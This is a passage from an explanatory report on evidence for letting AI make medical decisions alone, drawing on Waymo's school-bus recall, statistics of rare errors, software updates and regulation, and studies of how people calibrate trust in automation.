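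Police records show roughly how often human drivers crash, but medicine often lacks a comparable error rate for doctors. A state that wants to know whether software renews prescriptions more safely than doctors would have to measure the doctors' error rate too.

### School buses

Waymo's cars also had a fault that did not show up in its crash figures. American drivers must stop when a school bus shows flashing red lights and extends its stop arm, because children may be crossing the road. In 2025 Waymo's cars repeatedly slowed or stopped for such buses and then drove on.

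The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, opened an investigation in October 2025 after an incident in Georgia. FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo to file voluntary software recall regarding self-driving cars* reports that the incident prompted the school district in Austin, Texas, to review footage from its bus cameras. The district found about 20 violations since August. In one, a car drove on while a pupil was crossing, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

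None of the incidents involved a collision, as Waymo's chief safety officer noted in Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026). So the cars could have passed thousands of stopped school buses without affecting the company's crash rate, until a car hit a child. He was also confident that Waymo's cars behave better around school buses than people do. That may be true, but outsiders cannot calculate how often the cars failed without knowing how many stopped buses they met.

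Waymo updated its software by 17 November and filed a recall the following month. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the Austin school district counted five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had made the update.

A later incident involved a human mistake. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car stopped for a bus in Austin, and its software requested help from a remote worker in Michigan to determine whether it was "a school bus with active signals". NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that the worker wrongly answered no, and the car drove past while pupils were boarding. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

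The same problem arises in a clinic when a dangerous condition is rare. If 1 in 100 people with headaches has a haemorrhage, 30,000 cases include about 300 haemorrhages. A system that missed none of them would have shown that it misses a haemorrhage in fewer than 1 in 10,000 patients overall. But among patients who have a haemorrhage, the bound is 3/300, so the system might still miss 1 in 100.

### When the record stops applying

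The rule of three assumes that the system, its patients and its task stay the same, that the cases are independent, and that someone notices every serious error. Each of these assumptions can fail in a working clinic.

New kinds of patients can raise the error rate even if the software does not change. Suppose a system makes a serious error in 1 in 10,000 younger patients and 1 in 500 older ones. In a clinic where 5% of patients are older, the overall rate is about 1 in 5,100. In a clinic where half are older, it is about 1 in 950, more than five times as high. Waymo's crash rate relative to human drivers also varied by city in the IIHS study. It was 76% below the human rate in Phoenix, 35% below it in San Francisco and 4% above it in Austin, although the Austin sample was small.

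Decisions are not independent when every copy of a system shares the same weaknesses. KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models due to possibly not stopping for school buses* (2025) reports that the recall covered all of the company's fifth-generation vehicles in the United States. Those cars had not separately learned how to treat a school bus, so their miles were closer to one driver's long experience than to that of 3,000 drivers. In a clinic, 30,000 decisions might include only 3,000 distinct situations, each repeated ten times. If the system always responds the same way to the same situation, the repeats add no information, and the bound rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. A clean record also can't show how the system will handle situations that have not yet arisen, such as a safety warning about a new combination of drugs.

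Harm that nobody follows up makes the record look better than it is. If reviewers detect only a share *d* of serious errors, the rule of three limits the rate of detected errors, *d* × *p*, so the real bound is

*p* ≈ 3/(*d* × *n*).

If checks detect only one serious error in five, a clean record over 250 cases rules out only error rates above 6%, and showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 takes 150,000 cases without a detected error. Missed errors are a realistic concern, since more than 60% of patients did not respond when Penda Health phoned them after their visits. Austin's school district had cameras on its buses and a reason to check the footage. A clinic's nearest equivalent would be a link to hospital and death records, so that it learns when a patient it reassured becomes seriously ill elsewhere.

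### Updates and the regulators

After an update, a system's past record comes from a different version. Suppose doctors review 1,000 of a system's decisions each week, and the developer replaces the model every month. Doctors would review about 4,300 decisions from each version, enough to show at best that its serious error rate is below about 1 in 1,400. To reach 30,000 reviewed decisions, the developer would have to keep the same model for 30 weeks.

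Starting from zero after every update is usually too strict. A new version that shares most of its software with the old one and passes the same tests probably behaves similarly, so the Bayesian method can give the earlier record some weight, although deciding how much is difficult. Waymo pools the miles from all its software versions, partly because dividing them would leave too few for a useful comparison, and tests each new release against the company's safety criteria before using it. The 271.3 million pooled miles are good evidence about Waymo's whole programme, including how it develops and checks its software, but they don't establish that the latest version is as safe as the average of its predecessors.

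In medicine, the FDA can approve some updates in advance. Under guidance it finalised in December 2024, a manufacturer may include a "predetermined change control plan" in its application. The plan lists the changes the manufacturer expects to make, the tests each change must pass, and the risks it could create. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. Such a plan suits a narrow system such as IDx-DR better than a general medical chatbot, because IDx-DR's manufacturer can rerun it on a fixed set of retinal photographs with known answers.

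American carmakers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA mostly acts later, investigating when a fault appears. The Straits Times reports that on 9 November 2026 the agency began examining whether Waymo's school bus update had worked, because most of the violations it knew of came after Waymo said every affected car had the fix. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. The investigation covers 2,895 vehicles. It began about a year after the update, so a regulator that relies on recalls needs a way to limit the harm while it finds out whether the repair worked.

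A state that licenses medical AI could combine the two approaches by requiring developers to rerun a fixed set of dangerous cases before each update, then have doctors again review every decision for a set number of patients. Small changes would need only a short review, but if the developer switched to a new base model, most of the old model's record would no longer count.

### Average success and dependable performance

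Developers often describe an AI system by the hardest task it can complete, but a high-stakes decision-maker needs to succeed nearly every time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), from the research organisation METR, reports the length of task that AI models can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. For Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, that length was at least 16 hours at a 50% success rate but only about 3 hours at 80%. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the gap could be wider.

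An 80% success rate is far too low for most medical decisions. METR fits a curve in which the odds of success fall steadily each time the task doubles in length. If the curve through those two points also held at higher success rates, the 99% horizon would be about four minutes. This extrapolation is rough, because METR has too few tasks to measure such high reliability and most of them involve software rather than patients. But it does show that the tasks AI can do reliably can become much shorter as the required success rate rises.

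Stephan Rabanser, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues examined dependability more directly in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026). They tested 14 models on two sets of tasks. Besides average accuracy, they measured whether a model behaves consistently when it repeats a task, copes with small changes, fails predictably, and avoids severe errors. They found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability. Newer models may be more reliable, but a higher average score would not be enough to show it.

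Two systems that are both right 90% of the time may need different safeguards. Suppose the first always fails on the same tenth of cases, while the second has a 10% chance of failing on any case. Running the second system three times and taking the majority answer would raise its accuracy to about 97%, if its errors are independent. Repetition would not make the first more accurate, but its developer could identify the cases it gets wrong and send those patients to a doctor. Before any patient depends on a system, a hospital could find out which kind it has by running the same few hundred cases ten times each.

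## How people adjust their trust to the performance they see

Most patients and clinicians judge an AI system by what they have heard about it, perhaps including an exam score, and by the few answers they have seen, because they cannot test it on hundreds of cases before they rely on it. They may trust a poor system too much and follow its mistakes, or trust a good one too little and lose its benefits.

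### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is a behaviour, such as following a recommendation or leaving a machine to act. Trustworthiness is how well the system does its job.

Heavy use of a medical chatbot is weak evidence that people trust it and no evidence that they should. Whether people follow advice also depends on their options. A nurse in a clinic without a doctor may follow a triage tool she distrusts because she has nobody else to ask. A patient who trusts advice to go to hospital may still stay at home because she cannot get there.

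Lee and See describe three kinds of information that support trust:

- Performance is what the system does and how reliably it does it.
- Process is how the system works, and whether its method suits the situation.
- Purpose is why its designers built it, and whether their aims match the user's.

An exam score is evidence of performance, but only on exam questions. It gives little information about process, which is hard to inspect in a language model, and none about purpose. A patient might reasonably wonder whether a company that earns $4 from each renewal wants its software to refuse one. Lee and See report that trust based on several of these kinds of information tends to be sturdier than trust based on one.

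Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* trusted their automated navigation too much. It malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Some paper mill operators trusted automation too little and rejected controllers that could have helped them.

A general warning to distrust machines would not necessarily help people match their trust to a machine's performance. In a 1993 experiment that Lee and See describe, people who scored high for complacency about automation detected 53.4% of its failures in one condition, while those who scored low detected 18.7%. Lee and See suggest, as a hypothesis to test, that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the machine.

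### Faults in a simulated milk plant

Muir and Moray (1996), in *Trust in automation. Part II*, studied how trust changes when a machine makes mistakes. Participants ran a simulated milk pasteurisation plant, where they could control a pump themselves or leave it to the automation, and rated how much they trusted the automation.

The trust ratings depended mainly on how competent the automation seemed. Any sign of incompetence lowered trust, even a fault that had no effect on the plant's overall performance. Participants used the automation when they trusted it, took manual control when they distrusted it, and monitored it less as their trust grew.

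A later replication supports only part of this account. Jieun Lee (2020), in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, rebuilt the plant and tested 12 students. In the original experiments, the best predictor of people's early trust was faith, an expectation about future performance that goes beyond the evidence. In the replication, the best predictor was dependability, both early on and generally throughout. Across her experiments, Lee also found that failures could have relatively small effects on trust. The replication is too small to settle how much a harmless fault matters, but it is a reason not to assume the 1996 result always holds.

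Trust can recover after an error. Lee reviews a 1992 experiment in which trust was lowest when a fault first appeared, then partly returned even though the fault continued. She also describes *The more you know* (Kraus and colleagues, 2019), a study of automated driving in which the car occasionally asked the driver to take over. Trust dipped right after a request but otherwise kept rising as the car drove without error.

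These drivers could see that the car was working properly again. A patient whom a triage tool has wrongly sent home may have no such way to check its next answer. If she trusts the tool again because its developer announces a repair, she is relying on the developer's claim. Waymo's school bus update shows why someone should check whether a repair has worked.

### Abandoning an algorithm after seeing it err

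People can reject a machine even when it does better than they do. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) showed this in five experiments with 2,367 participants. In one, 361 people used application data to predict the class rank of past business students. A statistical model predicted the same ranks.

The researchers randomly divided participants into four groups. One group saw how 15 of the model's forecasts compared with the true results, another saw how 15 of their own compared, a third saw both, and the fourth saw neither. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine a bonus of up to $10. The choice applied to all of the next ten students, so participants could not use the model's forecasts for some and their own for others.

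People who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it. The table shows each group's stated confidence on a scale from 1 (none) to 5 (a lot).

| Results the participants had seen | Confidence in the model | Confidence in themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 3.04 | 2.70 |
| Their own | 3.17 | 2.47 |
| The model's | 2.49 | 2.60 |
| Both | 2.63 | 2.66 |

Participants clearly lost confidence in the model after seeing its errors, but did not clearly lose confidence in themselves after seeing their own. Preferring their own forecasts cost them money, since they would have earned an average of $1.78 with the model's forecasts and $1.38 with their own.

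Across the five experiments, 83% of the people who saw both sets of results saw the model do better. Even they were less likely to choose it than people who had never seen it perform, although in one experiment the difference could have been due to chance. The effect also appeared when participants chose between the model and another person, and in a task about airline passenger numbers where people's errors were nearly twice as large as the model's.

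Some loss of confidence was reasonable. In the first experiment, the model's predictions of students' ranks were off by an average of 23 percentile points. In the airline task, people who had not seen the model's results expected it to rank about 30 of the 50 American states exactly right, but it got 6. Those who had seen its results still expected about 15, which was closer to the truth, but they made the mistake of turning to a forecaster who was even less accurate.

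A near-perfect exam score could lead to similar disappointment. Patients who expect an AI system to be right 97% of the time may abandon it after a few visible mistakes, even if their doctor makes more.

Other experiments have found a preference for algorithms. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that people trusted predictions of things such as music popularity and romantic matches more when they thought the predictions came from an algorithm rather than an expert. The preference weakened when the alternative was their own prediction. These findings are compatible with algorithm aversion if people begin with a high opinion of algorithms and lose it when they see errors. The participants in the table who had seen neither set of results also had more confidence in the model than in themselves.

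Trust may also depend on what the decision is about. Logg and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which people who imagined being patients followed a recommendation to have an operation more often when it came from a doctor than when it came from a computer.

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, report that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly. A clinician might accept an AI system more readily if she can adjust its recommendations, but her acceptance would not show that the adjustments help patients. Clinicians could not adjust the decisions of an unsupervised system, so their willingness to use AI as an adviser does not show that they would let it decide on its own.

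### A stated score against an observed record

People hear a system's exam score, which is an accuracy figure, before they use the system, and they see its track record afterwards. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) reports the experiments that most closely match the choice between basing trust on exam scores and basing it on experience, because they varied both the accuracy people were told a model had and the accuracy they observed.

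In the first experiment, 1,994 people recruited online considered 40 real speed dates. For each date, they predicted whether one person wanted to see the other again. They then saw a model's prediction and could change their own. Halfway through, a screen showed how accurate they and the model had been on the first 20 dates.

At the start, the researchers told some participants that the model had scored 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% in earlier tests, and told others nothing. The figures were true, because the researchers had built four models with those scores. They chose dates on which all four models made the same predictions, and every participant's model was right on 80% of the first 20 dates. Any difference between the groups therefore came from what they had been told.

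Yin and colleagues measured how often people who disagreed with the model switched to its answer. Before the feedback screen, people told the model was 90% or 95% accurate generally switched more often than those told 60% or 70%, or given no figure. The stated accuracy explained about 6% of the variation in switching before the screen and still had an effect afterward, but explained only about 1.4%. Participants' ratings of their own trust followed the same pattern.

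Two further experiments varied the accuracy that people saw.

| Experiment | Participants | Accuracy they heard | Accuracy they saw | Effect of the stated accuracy after they saw the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,994 | None, 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% | 80% | Smaller, but still detectable |
| 2 | 757 in both versions | 60% or 90% | 55% | Not detectable |
| 2 | As above | 60% or 90% | 100% | Still detectable |
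| 3 | 1,042 | 50% or 90% | 55%, 80% or 100% | Still detectable at every level |

In the third experiment, all participants saw the same model predictions in the second half. Those who had seen a more accurate model in the first half followed it more, whatever score they had been told. People therefore adjust their trust to the performance they see, but a high advertised score can still have some influence after they see the model perform poorly.

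Participants in the experiment were sensible to keep giving the stated score some weight, because the researchers had calculated it from 500 speed daters, while participants saw only 20 results. A model that is right 80% of the time has about a one in five chance of getting 70% or less of 20 cases right. But the 500 test cases were the same kind of task as the 20 that participants saw. A medical exam is a different task from the one a patient sees the system do, so a patient who keeps giving the exam score weight after seeing the system fail may be making a mistake.

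Surprisingly, people who were told the model was 95% accurate and then saw it score 80% agreed with it more often in the second half than in the first. Yin and colleagues think this is because people mainly compared the model with themselves. Only 68 of the 1,994 participants had been at least as accurate as the model on the first 20 dates. The exception was a group in the second experiment who were told 90%, saw 55% and scored below 55% themselves. Their trust did not clearly increase.

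Outperforming the user is too low a standard for medicine. A chatbot can know more about headaches than the woman who lifted a suitcase and still be much more dangerous than a doctor. To judge how much to trust it, she would need to know how often a doctor makes the same mistakes.

The experiments tested laypeople in a single session with small stakes. A bonus of 10 cents for each correct prediction had no detectable effect, and Yin and colleagues caution that life-or-death decisions might be different. Their participants made the final prediction about every date and saw only a summary of the model's accuracy, while those in the 2015 aversion experiments saw each error and had to hand over all ten decisions. These differences may explain why seeing results increased trust in Yin and colleagues' study but reduced it in the 2015 experiments. The 2015 design is closer to an unsupervised medical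 decision because it required people to give up control.

### Fluent answers and patients' wishes

Language models complicate this because they can explain a wrong answer as smoothly as a right one. In *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025), Mark Steyvers and colleagues found that people who read the models' usual explanations overestimated how often the answers were correct. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. The gap between people's confidence and the answers' accuracy narrowed when the researchers changed the wording to reflect the model's confidence.

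In *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* (2025), Shruthi Shekar and colleagues asked 300 people without medical expertise to rate answers to health questions. Participants could not reliably tell AI answers from doctors' answers. They rated AI answers that physicians had judged inaccurate about as highly as the doctors' answers, and many said they would follow the inaccurate advice.

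Both studies used older models, and a more accurate model gives people fewer wrong answers to believe. But training a model to produce answers people like could increase trust without making the model safer, so patients' satisfaction is poor evidence that a system is ready to act alone.

People are more cautious when pollsters ask about AI in their own care. In a Pew Research Center survey published in 2023, 60% of Americans said they would be uncomfortable if their doctor relied on AI to diagnose disease and recommend treatment. Many had little experience of chatbots then, and the question did not describe AI acting without a doctor. The more recent polling on human review that KFF cites suggests that people still want a doctor involved. Someone can hold this view and still follow a chatbot's advice, so attitude surveys do not predict reliance very well.

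### Rare harms and personal experience

People learn from personal experience about faults that are common and easy to see, but the most dangerous medical errors are often rare and hard to notice.

| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Asks the same question twice | In 1 of 20 conversations | Never |
| Wrongly reassures someone who is seriously ill | In 1 of 10,000 conversations | In 1 of 1,000 conversations |
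| Chance that a user meets at least one of these faults in 20 conversations | 64% | 2% |

Tool B is ten times as dangerous, but most people would probably trust it more, because nearly two-thirds of Tool A's users would see a clumsy mistake, while 98% of Tool B's users would see no mistakes. If Muir and Moray are right that even harmless faults lower trust, competition for users would favour Tool B.

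Some users would also misread their own experience. A patient with a small bleed may feel better for a few days after Tool B wrongly reassures her, and recommend the tool to a friend. If the patient later collapses, the friend may never hear about it. Another patient may go to hospital on Tool A's advice, turn out to be well, and count the advice as an error, even though it was right given her symptoms.

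Growing trust can also make the record less informative. If people monitor a machine less as they trust it more, as they did in the milk plant, they will notice fewer of its later mistakes. A clinic's count of known errors could then fall while the real number stayed the same.

### From routine tasks to harder ones

Lee and See use the term "functional specificity" to describe how well a person's trust distinguishes between the things a system can do. A patient with high functional specificity might trust software to renew her blood pressure pills but not to assess new chest pain. With low functional specificity, she would trust the software equally for everything it does.

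In the milk plant study, participants who came to distrust one function of a component also trusted its other functions less. Their distrust did not spread to independent components or to other systems. Muir and Moray tested how distrust spreads, so we can only infer that trust spreads in the same way.

If it does, general-purpose chatbots are especially likely to be trusted more than they should be. A patient asks about a refill and about a sudden headache in the same text box, and the answers come under the same name and in the same tone, so she has little reason to think of these as separate components. Twenty refills without a problem could make her more willing to believe the chatbot when it says the headache is nothing to worry about, although refills provide no evidence that it can detect a haemorrhage. Distrust could spread too. A mistake over an appointment might lead her to ignore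 good advice about her heart.

Officials would make the same mistake if they let Utah's experience with renewals raise their trust in its acne trial, which uses a different company's system.

Developers can help people keep these judgements apart by offering a separate service for each authorised task and publishing each service's results separately. The software could also decline requests outside its scope and direct the patient to a person. A warning in the terms of service would probably help less, because few patients will remember it when they need it.

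### What institutions add

Most people trust an emergency doctor because of the system that trained her, can discipline her and allows them to sue, rather than because of her record. Lee and See make the same point about engineers, whom people trust because of the education and regulation behind the role.

This kind of trust depends on putting someone in the right category. When a company announces that its AI has passed a medical licensing exam, patients may place it in the category of doctors and assume that it has also had supervised training and is subject to discipline and liability. The AMA's objection to calling AI a physician partly protects its members' status, but preventing this confusion is also a practical reason for it. A state that licenses AI could reduce the confusion by giving the licences a different name and printing the permitted tasks on each one.

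Institutions can also collect evidence that no individual sees, because incident reporting brings together rare errors from many clinics. Tool B's typical user would never encounter its dangerous fault, but an agency that received reports on a million conversations could learn of about 1,000 cases. This works only if hospitals must report such cases.

Independent audits address the conflict of interest when a company assesses its own product. Doctronic's agreement rates came from doctors who work for the company, so the state's later decision to have outsiders review the data was an improvement. Auditors should choose the cases themselves and include patients whom the software reassured.

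Published results could give the public something like the feedback screen in the speed-dating experiments. A useful report would cover one task at a time and show how many cases reviewers checked, how many dangerous conditions the system missed, and how doctors did on similar cases. With the doctors' results, patients could compare the system with a doctor rather than with themselves. An average accuracy figure without these details could do harm, because people may keep relying on it after the system's performance has changed.

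The power to suspend a system limits the damage when everyone's trust in it is misplaced. This power works best when held by a body that did not promote the system. In Utah, the department that refused to suspend the Doctronic trial also oversees the office that arranged it. The department may have been right, but patients would have had more reason to believe so if an independent body had made the decision.

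Lee and See warn that legal measures fail to restore trust, and can make matters worse, when people think someone has violated their basic values. A patient might forgive a rare software mistake that the developer reported promptly, but she is less likely to forgive a company that hid the mistake, or one whose terms of service said it could not be liable for malpractice.
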